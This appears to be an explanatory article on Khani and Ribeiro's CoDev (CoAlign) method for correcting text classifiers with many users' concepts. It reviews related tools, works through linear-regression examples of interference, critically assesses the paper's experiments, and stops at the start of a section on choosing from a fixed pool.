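# CoDev: Khani and Ribeiro's method for collaborative alignment of NLP models

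## What problem was CoDev built to solve?

CoDev is a method for correcting a language classifier after its training. Several people can use it on the same model, each teaching the model one piece of behaviour, and it aims to keep each person's corrections from damaging the others'. Fereshte Khani and Marco Tulio Ribeiro developed it at Microsoft and released a preprint, *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (NLP stands for natural language processing), in May 2023. For the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year, they retitled the paper *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models* and renamed the method CoAlign. The method is the same under both names, and Microsoft's page for the NeurIPS paper still uses the old one. Ribeiro had moved to Google DeepMind by the time of the conference, and Khani has since moved to OpenAI. Their experiments used the language models GPT-3, BERT and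 RoBERTa, which are now several generations old.

### Text classifiers and their blind spots

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Developers collect texts that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its labels mostly match the human ones. For instance, Dixon, Li and colleagues trained one on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each marked toxic or non-toxic by human raters (*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, 2017).

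CoDev's main experiments covered three tasks. In sentiment analysis, the classifier labels a text as positive, negative or neutral. In natural language inference, it decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, a relation called entailment. (The full task also distinguishes contradictions from unrelated pairs, but Khani and Ribeiro used only two labels, entailment and no entailment.) In duplicate-question detection, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

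Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on labelled examples held back from training, but that figure can hide many failures. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested a RoBERTa model with 91.3% accuracy on the Quora task, above the human score on the benchmark. It failed every test pair that merely reversed a comparison, such as "Are tigers heavier than insects?" and "What is heavier, insects or tigers?" Commercial products have similar problems. Slides for a 2023 workshop talk, Khani and Ribeiro's *Collaborative Development of NLP Models*, list errors from Microsoft's sentiment service, which labelled "Buenos Aires is my birthplace" positive and praise of a Persian carpet as a work of art neutral. Another slide shows a model scoring "The main character of the movie was Muslim" as negative.

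### What a concept is

The natural response to the film sentence is to tell the model that religion carries no sentiment. Khani and Ribeiro call such an instruction a concept, meaning a set of inputs and the outputs a user wants for them. In their running example, "religion does not connote sentiment", the model should label "I'm Muslim" as neutral. A concept could also be a company's business rule or a point of grammar.

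Formally, each concept has a probability distribution over texts, and a text belongs to the concept if its probability is above zero. A function *f* gives the correct label for every text. The aim is to train a single model with the lowest average error across the base data (the original training set) and all the users' concepts, where each concept counts as much as all the base data.

No user can write out every sentence that mentions religion, or even a representative sample of them. But Khani and Ribeiro assume that a user can think of a handful of examples and, when shown a sentence, can judge whether it belongs to the concept and what its label should be. The problem is to use those examples and judgements to build a data set from which the model learns the whole concept. Khani and Ribeiro call this operationalizing the concept.

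Khani and Ribeiro want many users because no one person can think of all the concepts that matter. A study using an earlier tool of Ribeiro's offers some evidence that people represent one another poorly, at least in politics. In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) asked American progressives and conservatives to write harmless political statements that a toxicity filter wrongly flagged, both for their own side and in the role of the other. Independent raters accepted statements written for their own side about twice as often when the writer belonged to it.

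### How teaching a concept goes wrong

The standard way to teach a model a concept is to add training examples of it. Dixon and colleagues did this with some success. Early versions of their toxicity classifier gave high scores to "I am a gay man" because the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. They added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, choosing the amounts so that text containing each affected word was toxic about as often as text in the data as a whole. They then tested the model on template sentences, half of them toxic (such as "I hate all" followed by a group's name). The chance that the model scored a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one rose modestly, from 0.952 to 0.960, while the same measure on ordinary comments barely changed. The method required careful balancing, and the researchers took the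 affected words from a list of 51 that they had drawn up by hand.

Suppose a user adds many neutral sentences about religion without balancing them. The rule "every sentence with a religious word is neutral" fits all of them and is simpler than the concept. A model that learns this rule will label "I love Islam" neutral. Khani and Ribeiro call the rule a shortcut because it fits the training examples without capturing the concept. They call the error on "I love Islam" interference because that sentence falls under a different concept, "love X is positive", which another user may have already taught the model. Interference doesn't include cases where two users want different labels for the same sentence, which the method assumes don't occur. The model can also overfit, which means it learns the given examples without generalizing to the rest of the concept. For example, it may label "I'm Muslim"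 correctly but still mark down the film with the Muslim hero.

Natural language inference offers a clearer example. "All cats like tuna" entails "All small cats like tuna", because what is true of all members of a group is also true of any narrower group within it, a property linguists call downward monotonicity. The same inference fails with "some", since some cats may like tuna even if no small cat does. A model trained on many "all" pairs can learn the shortcut "going from general to specific is entailment" and then get "some" pairs wrong. It can also overfit, handling pairs that add an adjective but failing to recognize that a statement about "all animals" entails the same statement about "all cats".

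The worry about interference has support beyond the invented sentences about Islam, because Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) measured a very similar effect in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*. When they trained models on extra monotonicity examples, accuracy tended to rise for the direction of inference that dominated the new data (general to specific, or the reverse) and fall for the opposite one. They concluded that the models might not be capturing the link between words like "all" or "not" and the phrases they govern.

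### Earlier remedies

One answer is to have experts write the examples. Linguists had done so for inference, in the FraCaS test suite and the diagnostic set of the GLUE benchmark, but Yanaka and colleagues counted only 37 monotonicity problems among FraCaS's 346 and 93 among GLUE's 1,650. Those are enough to expose a weakness in a model but far too few to train one. The two sets also classified their monotonicity problems by different criteria, so Yanaka's group had to reclassify them before merging, which suggests that even specialists disagree about a concept's boundaries.

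Templates produce examples in bulk. CheckList, the tool that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, lets a user write a sentence with slots for words such as a negation, a positive verb and a thing, then fills the slots in every combination ("I didn't love the food", "I can't say I like the flight"). In CheckList's tests, three commercial sentiment services failed between 90% and 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." In a two-hour study with 18 practitioners, those with the full template tools found an average of 6.2 significant bugs each, compared with 2.2 for those without help. But a template only produces variations on sentences its writer has already thought of. All three services passed CheckList's "I am a black woman" tests, always rating the sentences neutral. When Ribeiro and Lundberg later had GPT-3 propose variations on tests of this kind,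 the first round showed that Microsoft's service rated "I am a racial minority" as negative.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a web platform where many people try to write examples that a model will get wrong and another person will get right. Other people check the successful ones, developers train a stronger model on them, and a new round begins. The examples are hard enough that models with over 90% accuracy on standard inference benchmarks could not exceed 50% on the later rounds of the data set that Dynabench's inference task started from. Finding them also takes longer as models improve. In those later rounds, crowd workers fooled the model less than one time in ten. The larger gap for Khani and Ribeiro's purposes is that Dynabench does not organize this work by concept. Contributors choose what to test, so a person who cares about religion and sentiment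 cannot tell when that topic has been covered.

AdaTest, presented in Ribeiro and Lundberg's 2022 paper, is the tool most similar to CoDev. It has a testing loop inside a larger outer loop. In the testing loop, the user starts with a few tests on a topic, each pairing an input with an expected result. For example, the model should not rate "I am an undocumented person" as negative. AdaTest puts about seven tests into a prompt, and GPT-3 writes dozens of similar ones. AdaTest runs these through the model and sorts them by how badly the model fails. The user reviews only the top few and keeps the valid ones, which go into the next prompt, so the suggestions gradually move towards inputs the model handles badly. One user began with "This is not good", which the model gave no chance of being positive. After the user had accepted a few suggestions, AdaTest proposed "I didn't think the eggs were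 very good", which the model rated positive with 94% confidence.

In the outer debugging loop, the user trains the model further on the tests it failed, then runs the testing loop again on the changed model.

Ten people with a machine-learning background found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Twenty-four people with no technical background tested a toxicity filter and found about ten times as many with AdaTest as with an improved imitation of Dynabench. They always used the imitation first, so some of that gain may come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg put a loose upper bound of 2.5 times on the effect of practice, which would still leave a fourfold advantage.

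Fixing errors was messier, because a fix could introduce a new error. Ribeiro and Lundberg trained a sentiment model on tests showing that neutral statements about immigration should not be labeled negative. The model stopped calling them negative, but it also began to label "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral, where the testers expected negative. The shortcut about religious words had turned up again under another topic. The researchers found this error in another round of testing and fixed it with another round of training. Across a wider set of topics, AdaTest's fixes rarely broke anything else that they could measure, whereas training on CheckList's template data often did.

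Ribeiro and Lundberg had therefore seen interference and could deal with it if someone found where it occurred, but AdaTest does not show users where to look. Its users stopped when finding more failures became "qualitatively difficult", which is a subjective judgment, and the procedure has no step in which someone who has just fixed the immigration topic rechecks what a colleague taught the model about religion. Rerunning the colleague's saved tests would reveal little, because the model has been trained on them. CoDev addresses this by keeping a small local model of each concept as a stand-in for its user and looking for inputs on which the shared global model differs from the local one.

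### CoDev's place in Khani's research

Khani had studied the same problem theoretically as a doctoral student at Stanford. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020), which appeared at the fairness conference FAccT in 2021, examines what happens when developers delete a misleading cue, such as the identity words in a toxicity classifier. Deleting the cue may not improve the model, and a toy example shows why.

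Suppose the true answer is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ and the misleading cue is *s* = *z*₁ + *αz*₂. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Many weightings fit this example, and training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without the cue, the weights are 2 on *z*₁ and 0 on *z*₂. With the cue, they are 1 on *z*₁, 0 on *z*₂ and 1 on *s*. Because *s* contains *αz*₂, the model now gives *z*₂ a total weight of *α*, even though *z*₂ never varied in training. If *α* is between 0 and 4, it is closer than 0 to the true weight of 2, so removing the cue makes the model worse. Otherwise, removing the cue helps or makes no difference.

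A correction's effect elsewhere thus depends on regions that the training data never covered. Khani and Liang also proved that balancing the labels against the cue, as Dixon and colleagues had done, does not guarantee that removing the cue will reduce error. Removing hair colour as a cue from a model that judged whether celebrities in photographs wore lipstick made it more sensitive to earrings.

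*Targeted Data Generation* (He, Ribeiro and Khani, 2023), a companion project, finds a model's weak spots automatically, whereas CoDev relies on a user to name a concept. Its method, TDG, groups labelled validation examples into clusters and picks out those where the model does badly. For each of these, it trains on part of the cluster to estimate how much accuracy rises on the rest of the cluster and how much it falls on the data as a whole. Clusters with a high gain and little harm go on to a stage borrowed from CoDev, in which GPT-3 writes more examples and people label them.

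After twelve people had each spent up to 90 minutes labelling, average accuracy in the weak clusters rose from 81.5% to 83.6% for sentiment and from 60.6% to 65.0% for inference. Overall accuracy rose by about half a point for sentiment and a sixth of a point for inference. The inference clusters averaged only 88 examples, so the gain there is based on few cases. On the Quora questions, TDG found no cluster worth augmenting, which He and colleagues attribute to inconsistent labels in the data set.

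With TDG, users don't have to guess where a model is weak. But TDG finds weaknesses by looking for errors against existing labels, so it cannot discover something users want that those labels don't express, such as a new business rule. Someone still has to name that concept.

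## How does CoDev teach one model many users' concepts?

While a user is teaching a concept in CoDev, that concept's local model helps find sentences worth labelling. Afterwards, the local models of the other concepts help check whether the new training has damaged those concepts.

### The objective

Khani and Ribeiro assume *k* users with one concept each. Inputs from the base data follow a probability distribution *P*₀, and inputs from the concepts follow *P*₁ to *Pₖ*. The global model *f̂* should make this average as small as possible:

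(error on *P*₀ + error on *P*₁ + … + error on *Pₖ*) / (*k* + 1)

The error on *Pᵢ* is the probability that *f̂*(*x*) differs from the correct label *f*(*x*) for a random text *x* from *Pᵢ*. With one concept, a model that is wrong on 4% of base inputs and 20% of the concept's inputs has an average error of 12%. With nine concepts, the base data has only a tenth of the weight in the average. A concept that rarely comes up in practice has as much weight as a common one.

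Nobody can calculate this average, because users can't draw random samples from their concepts. CoDev therefore has to find inputs for users to judge, preferably ones the model gets wrong, since labelling sentences it already handles correctly wastes their time.

Khani and Ribeiro illustrate the difficulty with a two-dimensional drawing. The base model's boundary separates nearly all of a new concept's points correctly and fails only in one small corner, where random samples from the concept would seldom land. But a handful of points is enough to fit a simple model to the concept alone, and the corner is where the two models disagree.

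The drawing relies on the idea that a complicated function looks simple over a small enough area, as a curve looks straight from close up. Khani and Ribeiro treat a concept as such an area. This won't always hold. Sentences about religion, for example, share a topic, but their correct labels could vary as much as those of any other sentences. A concept like that would need a more complex local model and more examples.

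### The loop for a single concept

Suppose other users have already taught the model some concepts, and a new user arrives with concept *i*.

1. The user writes a few seed examples with labels, such as "I'm Muslim", neutral. These are the start of the concept's data set, *Dᵢ*.
2. CoDev trains the local model *f̂ᵢ* on *Dᵢ* alone. At this point the global model has learned from the base data and the earlier concepts, but not from the new seed data.
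3. CoDev puts *m* examples from *Dᵢ* into a prompt, and GPT-3 writes similar ones. An example's chance of entering the prompt is proportional to |*f̂*(*x*) − *f̂ᵢ*(*x*)|, the gap between the two models' outputs on it.
4. CoDev measures the same gap on the new sentences and draws a batch of *b*, again favouring large gaps. The user rejects any that fall outside the concept and labels the rest, which join *Dᵢ*.
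5. After *L* rounds of generating and labelling, CoDev retrains the local model on *Dᵢ* and the global model on the base data and every concept's data, now including *Dᵢ*.
6. The process repeats from step 3 until a full pass adds nothing to *Dᵢ*.

Increasing *m*, the number of examples in the prompt, makes more of GPT-3's sentences belong to the concept, while decreasing it makes them more varied. To keep waiting times short, CoDev continues training from the previous version of each model instead of starting from scratch.

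Steps 3 and 4 resemble AdaTest's testing loop, except that CoDev's score comes from a second model that learns from each new label.

For their stopping rule, Khani and Ribeiro assume that the models have converged if *b* × *L* is large enough and they find no disagreement among the generated sentences. They don't specify whether the outputs in the formula are labels or probabilities. If they are probabilities, someone would have to decide how small a gap counts as agreement, because two neural networks almost never produce exactly equal probabilities.

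### Which model is wrong?

When the two models give different labels to a sentence, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose the user's seed examples are all neutral, so the local model labels everything neutral. The global model labels "The main character of the movie was Muslim" negative. The user labels it neutral, and the global model improves. The global model then correctly labels "I love Islam" positive. If the user accepts that sentence as part of the concept and also labels it positive, the local model improves. Early on, many corrections go to the local model because it has been trained on few examples.

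The user may instead reject "I love Islam" as belonging to another concept. The sentence then never enters *Dᵢ*, and nothing in the loop so far stops the global model from learning that all religious sentences are neutral. The later check against other users' concepts is meant to catch that error.

The models can also agree and both be wrong, which Khani and Ribeiro call false agreement. If both have learned to label sentences with a religious word as neutral, comparing them won't reveal the mistake. CoDev therefore sometimes draws sentences from the region where the models agree, and does so less often as confidence in the local model grows. Khani and Ribeiro describe this step in the text but omit it from their pseudo-code, and they give no schedule for reducing the draws.

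### Reaching the whole concept

CoDev depends on GPT-3 producing the right sentences. In its simplest form, the generator takes a random walk through the concept. It starts from a seed sentence *x*, and GPT-3 proposes a new sentence *x′*. If *x′* belongs to the concept, the walk moves there. Otherwise it stays at *x*, and GPT-3 proposes another sentence.

In an appendix, Khani and Ribeiro work out when this walk would visit sentences exactly as often as the concept's distribution *Pᵢ* requires. They assume that the concept contains finitely many sentences and that the walk can get from any one to any other. The long-run share of visits to each sentence is then fixed, and it equals *Pᵢ* if every sentence *x′* in the concept satisfies

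Σₓ *Pᵢ*(*x*) · *P′*(*x′* | *x*) = *Pᵢ*(*x′*)

where *P′*(*x′* | *x*) is the probability of stepping from *x* to *x′*, and a rejected proposal counts as staying put. This equation is simply the definition of a stationary distribution, so the result comes close to assuming what it sets out to show. There is no particular reason for GPT-3 to satisfy it. CoDev's actual loop is also a different walk, since it favours prompts on which the models disagree.

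Khani and Ribeiro need only a weaker condition, that the concept is connected. This means that any sentence in the concept can lead to any other through a chain of prompts, each with a nonzero chance of producing the next sentence. Given enough time, the walk will then reach every region where the model fails.

"Enough time" could be very long. For example, a concept might cover sentences in English and in a language GPT-3 knows poorly, while the seed examples are only in English. The user may never see a sentence in the second language. The local model can't help, because it only scores what the generator has already written, and the loop would stop with half the concept unexplored.

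### Checking everyone else's concepts

Once a user has finished, CoDev compares the new global model with the local model of every earlier concept. It reruns the same loop for each concept, but a person needs to label examples only if a new disagreement appears. Khani and Ribeiro compare this to regression testing, in which programmers rerun old tests after changing a program. CoDev, however, generates new inputs each time instead of relying on saved tests, and it uses the local model's outputs as the expected answers.

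CoDev would protect "I love Islam" this way after the religion user has rejected it. If another user has taught the model that "love X" is positive, that user's local model should label the sentence positive. If the global model has switched to neutral, the two models will disagree.

The number of comparisons grows quickly as concepts are added. Adding the fiftieth concept requires 49 comparisons, and adding all fifty requires 1,225, not counting repeats after repairs. Local models take little compute to run, which makes this more feasible, but each comparison also needs new sentences from the generator.

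Khani and Ribeiro give two accounts of who fixes the model when a new concept breaks an existing one. In the main text, the newcomer is responsible for not breaking other people's concepts. A figure in the appendix of the NeurIPS version shows the affected user adding data instead. Either person could do it if, as Khani and Ribeiro assume, one function gives the correct label for every text. In practice, the newcomer may not know what the earlier user wanted in a borderline case, and the affected user may have left the project.

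CoDev similarly protects the model's performance on the base data. This data is often too large to train on again in full, so CoDev treats the original base model as one more user. It trains on the base examples where the original model and the current global model differ most, which already have labels.

Interference can even be useful. Khani and Ribeiro imagine a world where bananas are the only yellow things. A model can then recognize bananas by colour alone, and the banana user's local model may use the same shortcut, so the two agree. When someone adds corn, colour is no longer enough, and the conflict shows that the banana concept needs more examples. Khani and Ribeiro think comparison with every other local model would probably expose a shared shortcut. That is plausible with many overlapping concepts, but much less so with two or three unrelated ones.

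### A worked example

To explain why interference occurs, Khani and Ribeiro analyse linear regression, a much simpler model. An input is a list of numbers called features, and its correct label is a weighted sum of them. There are fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. As in Khani and Liang's example of the misleading cue, training produces the weights with the smallest sum of squares, known as the minimum-norm solution.

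Suppose inputs have three features and a concept contains those with *x*₁ = *x*₂. The user's only example is [1, 1, 0] with label 2, so the first two weights must add up to 2. The local model is the minimum-norm solution, with weights [1, 1, 0]. Inputs in the concept can also vary along [0, 0, 1], but the user has given no examples in that direction. The local model puts no weight on *x*₃, which amounts to assuming that *x*₃ doesn't matter.

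The base data also has one example, [0, 1, 1] with label 2. The global model has to fit both, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2 and *w*₂ + *w*₃ = 2. If *w*₂ = *t*, the other two weights both equal 2 − *t*. The sum of squares is *t*² + 2(2 − *t*)², which is smallest at *t* = 4/3, so the global weights are [2/3, 4/3, 2/3].

Both models fit the user's example, but the base example has shifted some of the global model's weight onto *x*₃. On a concept input (*a*, *a*, *b*), the local model predicts 2*a* and the global model predicts 2*a* + 2*b*/3. They differ by 2*b*/3, so the disagreement region contains every concept input where *b* is not zero.

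Suppose the generator finds [0, 0, 1], and the user gives it the label 0. Then *w*₃ must be 0, so *w*₂ = 2 and *w*₁ = 0.

| Model | Weights | Prediction for [1, 1, 0] | Prediction for [0, 0, 1] | Prediction for (*a*, *a*, *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | [1, 1, 0] | 2 | 0 | 2*a* |
| Global, before the query | [2/3, 4/3, 2/3] | 2 | 2/3 | 2*a* + 2*b*/3 |
| Global, after the query | [0, 2, 0] | 2 | 0 | 2*a* |

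One label made the models agree on the whole concept. Their weights still differ because the local model only has to be right where *x*₁ = *x*₂. If the correct label for [0, 0, 1] had been 1, both models would have been wrong, and retraining would have moved both to [1, 1, 1].

Khani and Ribeiro add that only some lists of numbers are valid inputs, much as only some strings of words are sentences, which is why the method needs a generator to find them. (Their appendix suggests requiring *x*₁ to be odd, which would exclude [0, 0, 1] itself. A query at [1, 1, 1] with label 2 would do the same job.)

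### How many labels does it take?

Khani and Ribeiro's Proposition 1 applies once the local model is right, meaning that the concept's unobserved directions really have no effect on the label. It limits how many disagreements can remain. To calculate the limit, they take the unobserved directions that the base data hasn't already covered, project them onto the space that the base examples span, and count the dimensions of the result. Directions orthogonal to the base data add nothing to the count, because the base data can't shift any weight onto them.

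In the example, the only unobserved direction is [0, 0, 1], and the base data spans the line through [0, 1, 1]. That line doesn't contain [0, 0, 1], so there is nothing to set aside. Projecting [0, 0, 1] onto the line gives [0, 1/2, 1/2], which spans one dimension, so the limit is one query, matching the earlier calculation. If the base example had been [0, 1, 0], the projection would have been zero and the user would have had nothing to correct.

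The proposition gives this number as a maximum, but a poorly chosen query can make the user need more. For example, if we add a fourth feature that has no effect on the label and set it to zero in both original examples, the limit is still one. If the generator then finds [0, 0, 1, 1] before [0, 0, 1, 0], the models disagree there by 2/3, and the user correctly answers 0. This adds the constraint *w*₃ + *w*₄ = 0, and the minimum-norm solution becomes [1/2, 3/2, 1/2, −1/2]. The user has to answer a second query because the global model is still wrong about the third feature and is now also wrong about the fourth, which it had previously ignored.

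Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) had described the cause in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showing that a correctly labelled extra example can increase a minimum-norm model's error in other directions. If two features have true weights 2 and 0, an example in which both equal 1 gives the model weights of 1 and 1, so the second weight, which had correctly been 0, is now wrong. Proposition 1's proof derives the possible disagreements from the original data and doesn't account for how the global model changes after each answer.

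The proposition's number is better read as the number of well-chosen queries that are enough. In the four-feature example, the single query [0, 0, 1, 0] would have been enough. The safe upper limit is the total number of independent unobserved directions, which is two here. Khani and Ribeiro assume this total is very large for real concepts, so they want users to check only the directions that the merged data has changed.

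Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy was to keep the new model's predictions on unlabelled inputs close to the original model's. Khani and Ribeiro don't use this remedy because it needs a reliable original model, and CoDev's base model is wrong about part of the concept.

Proposition 2 extends the count to several concepts. The base data stays the same while one user works, but repairing interference adds examples to other concepts, and those can cause new conflicts. The count therefore includes overlaps with every direction in which the other concepts could vary, including directions that have no examples yet. The total is the sum over all *k* concepts.

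For instance, suppose the first user has finished with weights [0, 2, 0, 0], and the model gains a fifth feature that is always zero in the first concept. A second user adds the example [0, 0, 0, 1, 1] with label 2. The minimum-norm solution splits the label evenly, so the weights become [0, 2, 0, 1, 1]. The base data did not involve the fourth feature, but the first user's inputs can vary in it, so the global model now gives wrong answers for them. Labelling [0, 0, 0, 1, 0] as 0 moves the fourth feature's weight to the fifth, which corrects these errors. Proposition 2 allows for this extra query, whereas Proposition 1 has no term for it. But the proof of Proposition 2 follows the same reasoning as that of Proposition 1, so it has the same gap.

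### What the linear setting leaves out

The analysis assumes no labelling errors, but a single one can make the loop fail. If the user in the three-feature example had typed 1 for [0, 0, 1] by mistake, both models would have moved to [1, 1, 1]. They would then agree on every input in the concept, so CoDev would find no disagreement and stop, even though both models would be wrong wherever *b* isn't zero.

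Theories of learning several tasks often leave noise out. In *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) study linear models that learn one task after another without returning to earlier data. They also assume that one set of weights fits every task perfectly, which excludes tasks that contradict each other. They proved that if the tasks come in random order and can repeat, the average error on earlier tasks shrinks towards zero at least as fast as 1/*k*^(1/4) after *k* steps, whatever the number of features. Earlier work had shown that some other orders leave a lasting error. CoDev's users can arrive in any order, so it has to rely on stored examples and checks to prevent forgetting.

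The minimum-norm rule also depends on where training begins. According to *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of statistical theory, gradient descent on a linear model finds the perfect fit closest to its starting weights, which is the minimum-norm solution when those weights are zero. CoDev's neural networks start from weights learned on large amounts of text, so a direction that the user hasn't covered keeps whatever influence it already had.

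In the three-feature example, continuing from an earlier version of the model doesn't change the result as long as both examples stay in the training data. Training that starts from the base model, [0, 1, 1], still ends at [2/3, 4/3, 2/3]. Without the base example, it ends at [1/2, 3/2, 1], and the model predicts 2.5 for the base input, where the correct label is 2. CoDev retrains on only part of a large base data set, so which base examples it includes matters.

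Deep networks may have no equivalent of the minimum-norm rule. *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do* (2022) cites work by Vardi and Shamir suggesting that no such formula may capture which solution training picks, even for some two-layer networks. Khani and Ribeiro call their theory limited and say they wanted initial insights into why interference occurs and an estimate of how many examples would resolve it. The estimate is harder than the insights to apply to a network like RoBERTa, because nobody can list the unobserved directions of "religion does not connote sentiment" or count how many overlap with a set of film reviews.

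## What did the experiments show?

Khani and Ribeiro tried CoDev on trained language models in five experiments. Two compared it with AdaTest, two replaced the user with automatic or existing labels, and the last was a pilot with four people. The preprint and the NeurIPS version report the same numbers.

### Errors that AdaTest had missed

The first experiment used a RoBERTa-Large model trained to detect duplicate questions on Quora. The model classified 92.2% of the validation pairs correctly, but CheckList's templates had exposed several concepts that it handled badly. Khani and Ribeiro selected the six worst for the experiment.

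| Concept | What the two questions in an example pair ask | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | How to become more vocal; how to become more outspoken | 61% |
| More X = less antonym of X | How to become more optimistic; how to become less pessimistic | 0% |
| X person = not antonym of X | How to become a positive person; how to become someone who isn't negative | 14% |
| Order doesn't matter in symmetric relations | Whether tigers outweigh insects; which of the two is heavier | 0% |
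| Active and passive | Whether Anna loves Benjamin; whether Benjamin is loved by Anna | 1.4% |
| Modifiers change the question | Whether Mark Wright is a photographer; whether he is an accredited one | 22% |

The first five concepts describe duplicate pairs, and the last describes non-duplicates. A model could classify every pair in any one concept correctly by always giving the same answer, so training on these pairs can encourage it to learn shortcuts.

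Ribeiro and Lundberg had already used AdaTest to repair all six concepts. They started with five examples per concept and had about 42 tests for each after an average of 2.8 rounds. Khani and Ribeiro used those tests as CoDev's starting data, and CoDev quickly found about five more kinds of error in each concept, with many failures of each kind.

Two of the errors come from the "X person" concept. The repaired model treated "How can I become a mysterious person?" and "How can I become someone with no mystery?" as duplicates. It had apparently learned the shortcut of matching a description with any negated version of it. It also failed to match "How can I become a blind person?" with "How can I become someone who has lost his (physical) vision?", which Khani and Ribeiro class as overfitting. Other examples are more debatable. For instance, they count it as an error that the model distinguished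 "Is he an artist?" from "Is he an artist among other people?", but some readers would also consider these different questions.

CoDev had an advantage in this comparison because it began with everything AdaTest had found and then received extra labelling. Someone who spent the same extra time with AdaTest might also have found new errors, especially since the decision to stop had been a matter of judgement. Khani and Ribeiro don't report how long the search took, how many failures it found or how accurate the model was afterwards. The May 2023 preprint puts this comparison under the heading "CoDev with real users" but doesn't identify the users, and the NeurIPS version drops the heading. The examples are good evidence that AdaTest had left parts of these concepts unlearned, but weaker evidence that CoDev is the faster way to find them.

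### Does a new concept break an old one?

In the second experiment, Khani and Ribeiro chose two pairs of concepts that seemed likely to interfere and that AdaTest had supposedly fixed. For each pair and each tool, they trained one model on the original concept's data and another on the data for both concepts. They generated new examples of the original concept, kept those the two models disagreed on, and labelled 50 of them by hand. An example counted as broken if adding the new concept turned a right answer into a wrong one, and as fixed if it did the reverse.

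| Original concept, then new concept | Tool | Broken | Fixed | Neither | Broken, as a share of broken and fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "X person = not antonym of X", then "modifiers change the question" | CoDev | 7 | 5 | 38 | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| | AdaTest | 24 | 2 | 24 | 24 of 26 (92%) |
| "Synonyms", then "less X = more antonym of X" | CoDev | 9 | 20 | 21 | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| | AdaTest | 18 | 18 | 14 | 18 of 36 (50%) |

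Khani and Ribeiro give the broken and fixed counts out of 50. The Quora task has only two labels, so when two models disagree about a valid example, one of them must be right, and the example is either broken or fixed. The examples that are neither were presumably those Khani and Ribeiro disregarded as invalid, outside the concept or too unclear to label, and the last column leaves them out.

On that reading, CoDev still does better in both pairs, but by a smaller margin than 7 against 24 suggests, and in the first pair it broke more examples than it fixed. The samples are also small. Fisher's exact test estimates that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time for the first pair and more than 10% of the time for the second.

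The sample contains only examples where the models' answers changed, so the counts also don't show how often that happened. If CoDev's new data changed the answers to 200 of every 1,000 sentences and AdaTest's changed only 100, then at the shares in the table, CoDev would have broken about 117 sentences and AdaTest about 92. If AdaTest's data changed more answers than CoDev's, CoDev's advantage would be larger than the table suggests. Khani and Ribeiro could have settled this by reporting how many sentences they had to generate to find 50 disagreements.

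Khani and Ribeiro don't say whether labelling effort was equal for the two tools. They call the data sets from both tools small but don't give their sizes, so CoDev's may have contained more examples. They did the final labelling by hand and don't mention hiding which tool's models had produced each disagreement.

AdaTest may have been at a further disadvantage. Ribeiro and Lundberg built the data for each concept separately and then combined it for training. In ordinary use, someone would test the model trained on the combined data again and fix any new errors, a step Ribeiro and Lundberg describe as critical.

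They had also reported a much better result for AdaTest. After training on all six Quora concepts, their model fixed 11 of CheckList's topics and broke none. They counted a topic as broken only when its failure rate rose above 20%, so a model could get many more sentences wrong without breaking any topic. The two findings are therefore compatible.

### Starting from biased examples

A user's first few examples may be badly unrepresentative. To test an extreme case, Khani and Ribeiro defined a concept as all Amazon reviews containing "battery life" or "my skin". They took a biased subset in which every "battery life" review was positive and every "my skin" review was negative. A model could easily label these reviews correctly by identifying the product and ignoring the reviewer's opinion.

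Their base model was a BERT classifier trained on reviews containing the word "install". CoDev started with five positive battery reviews and five negative skin reviews, then added ten examples in each of five rounds, for a total of 60. A RoBERTa-Large model supplied the labels instead of a person. Khani and Ribeiro had trained it on Amazon's one-star and five-star reviews, and it was 98.6% accurate on validation data. For comparison, they trained the base model on the same number of random reviews from the biased subset, to represent ordinary data collection.

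| Model | Accuracy on the biased subset | Accuracy on the whole concept |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.7% ± 2.5 | 82.6% ± 1.7 |
| Ordinary data collection | 98.6% ± 0.9 | 80.7% ± 1.6 |
| CoDev | 94.9% ± 1.7 | 94.5% ± 1.1 |

The paper's clearest numerical result comes from comparing CoDev with ordinary data collection. Ordinary collection scored highest on the biased subset, where the shortcut works. On the whole concept, it scored 1.9 points below the base model, though that drop is close to the reported margins. CoDev scored 11.9 points above the base model on the whole concept, and its accuracy was almost the same with and without the bias.

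After seeing only the seed examples, the local model would likely label "The battery life is terrible" positive. The base model would probably label it negative, and the oracle's answer would correct the local model. Khani and Ribeiro did observe GPT-3 starting to write reviews without the bias.

That correction depends on a base model that doesn't have the same bias as the user. If the base model also treated every mention of skin as negative, the result would be false agreement.

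CoDev also had two advantages in this comparison, because it could generate new sentences with GPT-3 and it used disagreement to choose among them. Ordinary collection could draw only from the biased reviews, so it could not find a complaint about a battery. A third condition, in which GPT-3 wrote reviews without guidance from disagreement, would have separated the two effects. Without it, some or even most of the gain could come from the variety of GPT-3's sentences alone.

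The oracle makes the test easier to control and easier to pass. It represents a user who gives unrepresentative examples but can label almost any other review correctly. That is plausible for opinions about batteries, where people recognize a complaint when they see one, but less plausible for a concept whose boundaries the user hasn't worked out.

### Choosing from a fixed pool

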